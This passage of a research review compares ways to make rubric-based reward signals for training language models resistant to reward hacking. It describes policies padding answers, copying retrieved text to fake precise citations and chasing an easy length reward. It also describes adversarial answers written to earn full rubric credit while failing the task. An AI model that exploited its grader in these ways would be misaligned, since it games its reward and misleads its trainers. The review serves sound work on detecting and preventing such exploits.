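The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right output format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy with 80.7% of outputs correctly formatted, while GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy with 76.3% correctly formatted. Subtracting only the mean gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, which may be why the policy did not learn the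 format.

Normalising did not stop an easy reward from dominating a hard one. On maths problems, the policy received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. It maximised the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Halving the weight of the length reward made little difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a competition maths test, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

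Programs computed the rewards in *GDPO*, and its results are benchmark scores, so it doesn't test whether its method stops a policy from fooling a judge. Its finding about easy rewards probably still applies to rubrics. If one of four rubrics is much easier to satisfy than the others, lowering its weight may not be enough.

### Balancing the parts of a rubric

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, had GPT-5.4 sort the rubric criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. During ordinary training, the total rubric score rose while the score for communication style stagnated. Scores on conciseness criteria, which make up a third of that dimension's weight, declined steadily. The policy listed irrelevant or redundant content to meet more of the other criteria, and its win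 rate on Arena-Hard v2.0 fell.

Xia and colleagues blame the weights. Dimensions with many heavy criteria dominate the total, so the policy gains by sacrificing the others. Their remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), adapts GDPO to the dimensions of a rubric. The judge's verdicts stay the same, and only the arithmetic changes:

rᵢd = weight of the criteria in dimension d that answer i meets / weight of all criteria in d

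zᵢd = (rᵢd − μd) / σd

Rᵢ = average of zᵢd over the dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers

advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Here μd and σd are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores on dimension d. Each prompt's rubric covers two to five dimensions, so the average includes only those.

Suppose a rubric has dimension A with 80% of the weight and dimension B with 20%, and the policy writes three answers.

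| Answer | Score on A | Score on B | Weighted total | Normalised A | Normalised B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | +1.41 | −0.71 | +0.35 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | −0.71 | +1.41 | +0.35 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Under the weighted total, the first answer wins because it is slightly better on A. Under FRDA, the first two answers tie, so training no longer favours giving up B to improve A. The second answer's lead on B is three times the first answer's lead on A, but FRDA discards this difference because it measures each lead only relative to the spread within its own dimension. FRDA also discards the weights between dimensions, which is a problem if the designer gave A 80% on purpose.

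Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, using 6,400 prompts from each of RubricHub's chat, science and medical parts. The table shows average scores over steps 400 to 600. The three rightmost columns give the gain over training on the raw rubric score.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Raw rubric | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 61.75 | 67.41 | +1.27 | +2.13 | +5.05 |
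| ResearchQA (science) | 60.65 | 79.56 | +2.21 | +1.86 | +3.60 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.36 | 40.71 | +3.23 | +4.24 | +8.99 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.59 | 53.76 | +1.78 | +1.57 | +1.92 |

Dropout helped on all four benchmarks at both rates. This is useful support from a separate team, because the original experiment had few runs. FRDA did better than dropout on chat and science, and about as well in medicine, where RubricHub's weights are the most evenly spread. This fits the explanation that FRDA corrects uneven weights, although three domains are limited evidence.

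It is less clear how much of FRDA's gain comes from less hacking. On Arena-Hard, the raw rubric run fell from a peak of 70.79 to a late average of 67.41, and the FRDA run fell from 74.25 to 72.46. FRDA's late average was 5.05 points higher, but about 3.5 of those points were already there at the peak, and only 1.6 came from the smaller decline. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with an answer key, the FRDA run fell further from its peak than the raw rubric run did. On ResearchQA, the raw rubric run barely declined, so a smaller decline explains little of FRDA's gain there.

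FRDA's answers give more direct evidence of reduced hacking. On Arena-Hard, they were 30% shorter than the raw rubric's at step 450 and 13% shorter at step 600, and they met more of the conciseness criteria. Slower learning can't explain the difference, because FRDA's training reward rose as fast as the raw rubric's. FRDA's answers were still getting longer when training ended.

Xia and colleagues' ResearchQA scores stayed steady, but in *Rubric Dropout* the same Qwen3-4B model peaked at 63.2 and averaged 41.6 late in training. The judge may explain part of the gap, since Xia and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini and *Rubric Dropout* used GPT-4o-mini. The two teams also graded the benchmark differently and sampled different numbers of answers per prompt.

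Xia and colleagues also tried the simplest form of balancing, an equal average of the raw dimension scores. With this average, the three answers in the example would score 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, and the second would rank first. The trained policy averaged 64.76 on Arena-Hard, 2.65 points below the result with the raw rubric. Their explanation is that a dimension whose scores vary widely, perhaps only because the judge is unsure, dominates the average.

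A plain mean of several rubrics does the same thing. Normalising can magnify noise, as it did when Fan and colleagues gave all criteria equal gain. It may have worked better here because each dimension pools several verdicts.

### Adding a holistic preference model

Balancing a rubric's dimensions can't make up for a quality that the rubric omits. Xia and colleagues' second method, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), therefore uses a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on preferences between whole answers. Much of what this model rewards is already in the rubric, so adding its score directly would count those qualities twice. To avoid this, RSDC keeps only the part of the preference score that the rubric's dimensions don't predict.

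With a single rubric dimension, the calculation is short. Let a be an answer's normalised score on the dimension, p its normalised preference score, and ρ the correlation between the two. Then

new information = (p − ρa) / √(1 − ρ²)

If ρ is 0.6 and a is 1, the rubric predicts a preference score of 0.6. An answer that scores 0.6 gets nothing extra, and one that scores 1.2 gets 0.75. With several dimensions, Cholesky whitening, a matrix calculation, does the same for each in turn, ending with the preference score. RSDC then averages the results with equal weights.

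| Reward in training | Peak on Arena-Hard v2.0 | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rubric | 70.79 | 67.41 |
| Preference model alone | 78.03 | 77.08 |
| Sum of both | 79.00 | 78.12 |
| FRDA with the preference score as an extra dimension | 79.03 | 78.13 |
| RSDC | 81.20 | 79.58 |

The combinations beat either reward alone, and removing the overlap added about 1.5 points. The largest difference, though, is between the first two rows, where a single preference model beat the raw rubric by 9.67 points. It also beat FRDA's 72.46, so replacing the grader improved the score more than rebalancing the rubric did. This may be partly because Arena-Hard uses a language model to choose the better of two answers, which is close to what the preference model learned to predict. The experiment covered only chat, and Xia and colleagues did not track a separate measure of hacking for these mixtures.

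*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports that whether a preference model or a rubric improved scores more depended on the benchmark. Training a seven-billion-parameter policy with the same preference model raised its WritingBench score from 50.4 to 58.7, slightly more than training with a rubric did. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the preference model lowered the score from 57.1 to 56.1, while the rubric raised it to 64.7.

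The main subject of that paper is a reward with three parts. A judge scores the answer on a rubric written for the prompt (sᵣ) and separately gives it one overall grade (s_g). Programs check constraints such as length or required words (s_c). For prompts with such constraints, the reward is

R = (sᵣ + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α)

The researchers lowered α from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps, because overall grades separate the answers less well once most of them are decent. They also ran a comparison with the same prompts and settings throughout. The first results column below shows how accurately the reward ranks existing answers. The second shows the policy's average score on IFEval, IFBench and WritingBench after training, compared with 40.3 before.

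| Reward | Ranking accuracy on RewardBench v2 | Trained policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 77.0 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall grade | 84.7 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall grade and programs | 85.1 | 49.9 |

The overall grade made the reward much better at ranking but improved the trained policy by only 0.6 points. Adding the programs showed the opposite pattern. One likely reason is that the same judge model produced both the rubric score and the overall grade, so the grade added a second question but not a second judge. The fading weight may also have reduced the grade's effect. Whatever the cause, a combination of scores that ranks existing answers better may hardly improve a policy.

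A further test shows why the programs helped. The researchers scored the same 16 answers to each of 100 prompts ten times. An answer's advantage changed sign in 18.6% of cases without the programs and 11.8% with them. When the sign changes, training would reinforce an answer on one occasion and discourage it on another. The programs also raised how often the highest-reward answer met every checkable constraint, from 48.0% to 69.5%. These figures measure reliability, and the training results are benchmark gains. The study did not test whether the trained policies had learned to exploit the judge.

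### Rubrics written from several points of view

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of one rubric with several for the same prompts. A language model writes five rubrics for each prompt, in the roles of a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. A program then pools the criteria and deletes only exact duplicates, so a concern that several roles express in different words counts several times. One judge applies the pooled rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

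One of their examples is a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric written in a single voice gives its highest weight to listing all the companies, which no answer of reasonable length can do properly. The pooled rubric rewards an answer for saying that the request is impractical, narrowing the scope and avoiding unverifiable claims.

For training, GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers. The policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned from 2,000 questions that people had put to ChatGPT.

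| Rubric in training | BiGGen Bench | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.8 | 25.6 |
| One voice | 60.0 | 26.0 |
| One voice, after seeing a sample answer | 62.0 | 28.7 |
| Five roles, after seeing a sample answer | 63.7 | 32.1 |

The five-role rubric outperformed a single-voice rubric on both benchmarks, though the gain on BiGGen Bench, which covers general abilities, was only 1.7 points. The medical gain came mostly from communication quality, which rose from 43.0 to 55.1, and instruction following, which rose from 35.5 to 42.0. Accuracy and completeness were slightly lower than with the best single-voice rubric. Several of the roles emphasise clear explanation, so the added criteria may have led the policy to favour it.

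The pooled rubric is also longer, since each role typically contributes three to seven criteria. To separate the effect of variety from that of length, Fu and colleagues wrote the single-voice rubric five times and pooled the results in the same way. They used this control only for choosing the better of existing answers, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct both writing the rubrics and judging the answers.

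| Rubric for judging | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One voice, once | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| One voice, five times | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| Five roles | 51.2 | 55.1 |

Repetition accounted for about a third of the gain, and the roles accounted for the rest. This supports the idea that rubrics help more when their writers look for different things, and it is consistent with the weak results for panels that differ only by random seed. Having a language model merge similar criteria and remove conflicting ones lowered scores by at least five points on each benchmark, so the apparent redundancy was useful. Block Dropout's results suggest the opposite for training, where repeated criteria can keep rewarding a trick. The five-times control was not run in training, so it is unclear how much of the policy's gain came from the roles and how much from the longer rubric.

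Fu and colleagues tested whether rubrics could be hacked, but they did not test trained policies. For 400 prompts, they told GPT-4o to write an answer that met every criterion of a rubric but was as poor as possible in every respect the rubric ignored. GPT-4o then graded each answer from 0 to 10. Answers written against single-voice rubrics could pass despite their low quality, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the missing criteria. The test did not include the repeated single-voice rubrics, so it can't separate the effect of variety from that of length either. GPT-4o also had only one attempt per rubric, whereas a policy in training tries thousands of answers and learns from those that score well.

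## Better rubrics and better judges as an alternative

Averaging several rubrics corrects a gap only if at least one of them covers it. A developer could instead improve a single rubric or the judge that applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished a rubric's gaps from a judge's errors, and researchers have since proposed remedies for both. Their results are also relevant to whether protection comes from the number of criteria or their content.

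### Criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* that grading errors do most of their damage among the answers with the highest rewards. They use the same formula as Monteiro Paes and colleagues, in which training with a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ). Suppose that both the rewards and the true quality of the starting policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let q(u) be the true quality of an answer with reward u. Then

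average quality after training = ∫ q(u) e^(u/λ) du / ∫ e^(u/λ) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is a weighted average of quality, and the weight rises steeply with the reward. If λ is 0.1, the top tenth of the reward range carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%.

With the same λ, a grader that ranks every answer correctly raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. If the grader reverses the order of the worse half, quality still reaches 0.90. If it reverses the better half, quality reaches only 0.60, although the policy has moved just as far from its starting model. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a grader that ranks only the best tenth correctly comes close to the best possible result once the policy has moved a moderate distance.

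The theorem assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal rewards. It therefore can't represent a judge that scores the longer of two equally good answers higher, and much reward hacking begins with this kind of bias.

Rubrics are often worst at telling strong answers apart, because those answers meet every criterion and tie. Zhang and colleagues break such ties by comparing answers. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt, and the current rubric then scores a pool of answers from other models. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers, turns the differences into new or sharper criteria, and the process repeats. In one medical case, two answers were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met.

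The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no post-training, using several versions of the rubrics. The table gives each policy's win rate against the post-trained Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Rubric in training | General prompts | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
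| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Refined with four pairs from varied models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

One pair of excellent answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro helped more than one pair of good answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both used one comparison, so the difference comes from the content of the criteria. The effect of going from one pair to four is harder to interpret, because more comparisons can also produce more criteria.

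Zhang and colleagues deliberately followed Gao and colleagues in using GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, but this meant that GPT-4.1's own judgments counted as correct. The HealthBench score is more independent because physicians wrote the criteria. It rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

Refining the rubrics delayed overoptimisation but didn't prevent it. In longer runs on medicine and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined only late in training. The most refined rubrics were still less accurate on strong answers than on weaker ones. They agreed with GPT-4.1 on 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3%, and on 69.8% of pairs of weaker ones. Ties counted as errors, so these figures can't be compared with the 50%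 expected from guessing.

The new criteria also do little to correct the one-sidedness that Mahmoud and colleagues found. When a language model sorted the refinements made for medical prompts, the largest category, at 16.7%, required explicit statements or justifications. Penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%, and they came more often from comparing good answers than from comparing excellent ones. Excellent answers seldom contain the faults that a penalty would target, so comparing them gives little reason to write one.

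### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for those faults on purpose. In one of their examples, a question asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia earns full reward. Their method searches for such answers before training starts:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion while failing the task, and names the defect.
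2. The judge checks that the answer earns full reward.
3. A second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is present and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric and keeps the criteria that were sound.
5. The revision stands only if the answer now fails a criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.

The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. Fu and colleagues used a single attack of this kind to measure how weak a rubric was, whereas here every successful attack leads to a repair.

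On nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics written directly from the prompt identified the better answer 70.1% of the time. The method of Zhang and colleagues reached 74.0%, and attack and repair reached 77.1%. The average number of criteria hardly changed, rising from 4.36 to 4.66 on one of the benchmarks. This is the clearest evidence that better criteria can help without a longer rubric.

The attacks need both a concrete answer and a deliberate defect. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote an answer that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect.

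Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 chat prompts. The table shows their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, corrected for answer length.

| Policy | Untrained | Rubric written directly | Method of Zhang and colleagues | Attack and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
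| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

Attack and repair came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three benchmarks, but for the strongest policy its lead here was only half a point. The experiments don't track the training reward against a reference evaluation, so they give only indirect evidence about reward hacking. Some of it comes from the communication scores on HealthBench-Hard, where policies trained on repaired rubrics gained 2.5 to 3.6 points over the untrained models, while those trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues lost 0.3 to 1.5. This fits the suspicion that comparing strong answers mainly adds content to a rubric.

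The same Gemini model wrote the rubrics, attacked them, confirmed the defects, repaired them and reviewed the repairs, so a defect it fails to detect survives all five steps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can enter the rubric. The attacker also tries only a few answers per prompt, so it may miss an exploit that a policy would find over hundreds of training steps.

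### Revising a rubric while the policy learns

Other methods add criteria after the policy's answers reveal gaps in the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini examines eight such pairs and turns differences that the rubric ignores into about eight new criteria. In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an unnecessary remark about solubility earns the same reward as a focused one until a new criterion separates them.

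Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound:

error in the training update ≤ C × (total weight of the missing criteria)

C depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. But the formula assumes every criterion in the rubric belongs there, so it doesn't include the harm from adding a wrong one. In training, the method improved results by up to 8% over the unchanged rubrics.

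*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) revises the rubric at every step while training a research agent, which searches the web and writes long answers with citations. GPT-4.1 writes the initial criteria using search results, so they can include facts that the policy hasn't learned. During training, it reads the policy's answers and adds positive criteria for useful findings and negative criteria for tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look precise.

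To keep the rubric short, Shao and colleagues retain the added criteria whose scores vary most between answers and drop any on which all answers score the same. This could undo a successful repair, because once the policy stops copying, all answers score the same on the criterion against copying and it is dropped. The policy could then start copying again until GPT-4.1 rewrites the criterion. Favouring criteria whose scores vary also carries the risk that *Rubric Dropout* suspected in POW3R.

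Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's own research agent. That gain is relative to the agent before training, so it doesn't show how much the revisions contributed.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, come closer to isolating that effect. They divide training into stages and change the rubric only between stages. Criteria fall into groups by importance and by how they depend on the facts of the prompt. A group that the policy fails more often than average gains weight:

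weight = base weight × e^τ

τ increases by η × (the group's failure rate − the average failure rate)

Here η is the step size. Limits on τ prevent an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one. A language model also rewrites vague criteria, for example replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". The new wording is kept only if the judge then agrees more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers and a reviewer confirms that the requirement is unchanged.

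| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard | Score on questions about dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Dr. GRPO | 13.28 | 25.72 |
| Final revised rubric from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Full method | 13.02 | 26.35 |

(For the X-ray questions, they used the version of the model that reads images.)

The full method beat ordinary GRPO, but Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division by σ, did about as well without any revision. Dr. GRPO also came close to the full method where Fan and Yoon report their largest gain. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, a small Gemma model scored 51.6 with GRPO, 72.0 with the full method and 70.8 with Dr. GRPO. Comparing the method only with ordinary GRPO therefore overstates its value.

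Freezing the rubric's wording and weights while keeping the rest of the method lowered scores by 3.17 points on HealthBench-Hard and 4.40 on the X-ray questions, so the revisions mattered in this set-up. Retraining on the final rubric recovered only 5% and 21% of the gains, respectively. Fan and Yoon suggest that the policy learns less from requirements emphasised late in training if they apply from the start. They ran each setting only once, so the experiments need repeating.

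If the order of the revisions matters, the method partly resembles using several rubrics. A revised rubric is a sequence of rubrics for the same prompt, and a trick raises the reward throughout training only if it works under every version. Unlike random rotation between fixed rubrics, which leaves the average target unchanged, a revision moves the target away from a trick that has already appeared. However, the versions are far from independent. Fan and Yoon's method left 55% of the HealthBench criteria unrevised, and the same kind of model usually writes every version.

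### Rules about how to answer

A rubric with a longer and more accurate list of facts may still reward an answer that buries the important advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, ordinary rubric training in medicine gained 5.5 points of coverage and lost 28.1 on the physicians' criteria. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the gain was 17.7 and the loss only 8.2. A developer who relied on the second judge could easily have called the training a success.

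The paper's remedy, ProRubric, replaces a checklist of 20 to 30 items with two to five protocol-level criteria. In medicine, these follow the stages of a consultation: ruling out dangerous causes, deciding on tests, and telling the patient where to go next. A language model sorts the old items into these stages and rewrites each group as a paragraph describing what a good answer achieves. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, such as "the answer fails this stage if it delays urgent care, whatever else it contains." The judge gives one verdict per stage, and each stage carries the combined weight of its original items.

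Unlike grouping alone, the failure clause can penalise a fault that no checklist item mentions. The table shows this difference using the editing test that exposed the weighted sum's faults. Its values are changes in reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups with the original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
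| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

They also tried a more direct rule, which applies the same single criterion to every prompt. The answer must address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The results below are averages over three training runs.

| Reward in training | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
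|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with the rule about answering | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with the rule about answering | 43.1 | 35.3 |

ProRubric recovered 38% of the loss, and adding the extra rule raised this to 61%, without reducing coverage. Most of ProRubric's gain in medicine doesn't depend on its wording, since using one overall score for the original checklist reached 36.7. The wording mattered more in science. There, ProRubric recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost on a separate measure of appropriateness, while the methods that kept the original criteria separate or only regrouped them recovered at most 3.2.

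The single rule's success seems to contradict the findings of Ryu and colleagues, who added two general criteria to their medical rubrics and gained almost nothing. The difference may be due to weighting, since the new rule carries between a sixth and a third of the total weight. The rule also covers nearly the same ground as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement on that test was to be expected. For this reason, the researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric.

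The judge also applied the rule badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the training judge's verdicts that the untrained model had broken the rule, and rated 52% of them unwarranted. The rule mostly penalised length and was much less sensitive to the removal of an answer's key sentence. Moonshot's prescriptive rubrics for K2 are easier to apply because they ban something specific, but they cover much less.

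ProRubric still adds up the scores of its stages, so adding material to an answer can still raise its score. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model and 11,700 for the weighted sum. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric policy over the untrained model in about two thirds of the comparisons it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80%.

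A simpler use of rubrics did better in medicine than any of these rewards. The researchers fine-tuned the same model to imitate existing answers, each the highest-scoring of six samples on a rubric. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on HealthBench. Choosing the best of six samples optimizes against a rubric far less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do, so the model has less opportunity to exploit the rubric's gaps. But imitation lowered the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points, whereas ProRubric left it almost unchanged. Imitation also lowered a larger model's score on difficult science questions by 12 points.

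### Judges that apply rubrics more reliably

A well-written criterion doesn't help if the judge credits answers that don't meet it. Fan and Yoon measured this with a deletion test. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one case, the criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived, and the judge credited an answer that only said guidelines differ between regions.

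Their method therefore has the judge give three scores for each criterion, based on whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three. Removing both these checks and a cap on rewards for answers that make unsupported claims lowered performance by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.59 on the X-ray questions. The same judge gives all three scores, so a misreading can affect them all.

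*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a program for part of the grading instead of leaving it all to the language model. The Huawei team trains models to answer questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position, the GRM only extracts that value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. About 61% of the criteria in the GRM's training data were of this kind. For the others, the GRM gives no credit, half credit or full credit.

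The team also limits the GRM's input. The GRM doesn't receive the correct value for a criterion that a program will check, because it might copy that value instead of reading it from the answer. It doesn't receive the image either, because it might solve the task itself and give an incomplete answer credit for that solution.

Training raised the share of criteria that the GRM handled correctly from 71.7% to 95.0%. The team then tested it on 1,000 deliberately bad answers. The last three columns of the table show how often it wrongly gave them credit.

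| Set-up | Correct on ordinary answers | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| GRM also sees the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The version without a program was slightly more accurate on ordinary answers, so a standard accuracy test would have shown no reason to use a program. The program helped only on answers designed to cause errors, which are the kind that training can reinforce. Even the full method wrongly gave credit on 18% of the adversarial tests.

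Policies trained with the full method averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 image benchmarks, depending on the training data. Policies rewarded only for the final answer averaged 76.4 to 77.4, and the untrained model scored 73.5. The final-answer reward used no rubric, so this comparison doesn't show how much the programs or the hidden information helped. The method also includes a veto for failed essential criteria, which may account for part of the gain.

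### Comparing the remedies with several rubrics

| Approach | Errors it addresses | Extra cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rubrics for the same prompt | Gaps and narrow tastes that the rubrics don't share | More verdicts per answer, unless training uses one rubric at a time | Shared gaps and the judge's errors |
| Criteria from comparing strong answers | Ties and wrong rankings among the best answers | Strong answers and comparisons for every prompt | Faults that strong answers rarely contain |
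| Attack and repair before training | Gaps that an attacker can find | Several rounds of model calls for every prompt | Defects that the attacking model doesn't recognise |
| Revision during training | Exploits that the policy has started to use | Calls to another model throughout training | Harm done before the revision |
| Protocol-level criteria | Easy points that make up for a missed decision | One rewrite for every prompt | Trade-offs between stages |
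| Trained judge with programs | Credit for missing or wrong content | Training data for the judge and a program for each type of value | Gaps in the rubric |

Several of these results count against the idea that more criteria give more protection. Attack and repair made rubrics better while barely changing their length, and ProRubric did better with far fewer verdicts per answer. But these experiments varied the criteria within one rubric. They didn't compare one carefully repaired rubric with several ordinary ones using the same resources, so they don't show which works better.

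Developers can combine these remedies because they act on different errors. Some combinations have already been tested in training. ProRubric with the rule about answering did better than either alone, and Fan and Yoon found that both revision and evidence checks contributed to their results. The Huawei team merged checklists from several models into one rubric and applied it with their trained judge, but their main results don't separate the two effects. Yang and colleagues describe their repairs as complementary to dropout and to revision during training, but they trained policies on the repaired rubrics without adding either method.

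Attack and repair could also be useful for a rubric ensemble. The attacker would have to write a bad answer that earns full reward from every rubric. Any success would reveal a gap that all the rubrics share, which averaging can't remove. The repaired criterion would have to go into every rubric or become a veto, since averaging would dilute a penalty that only one rubric imposes. None of the methods above has been tried on an ensemble in this way.
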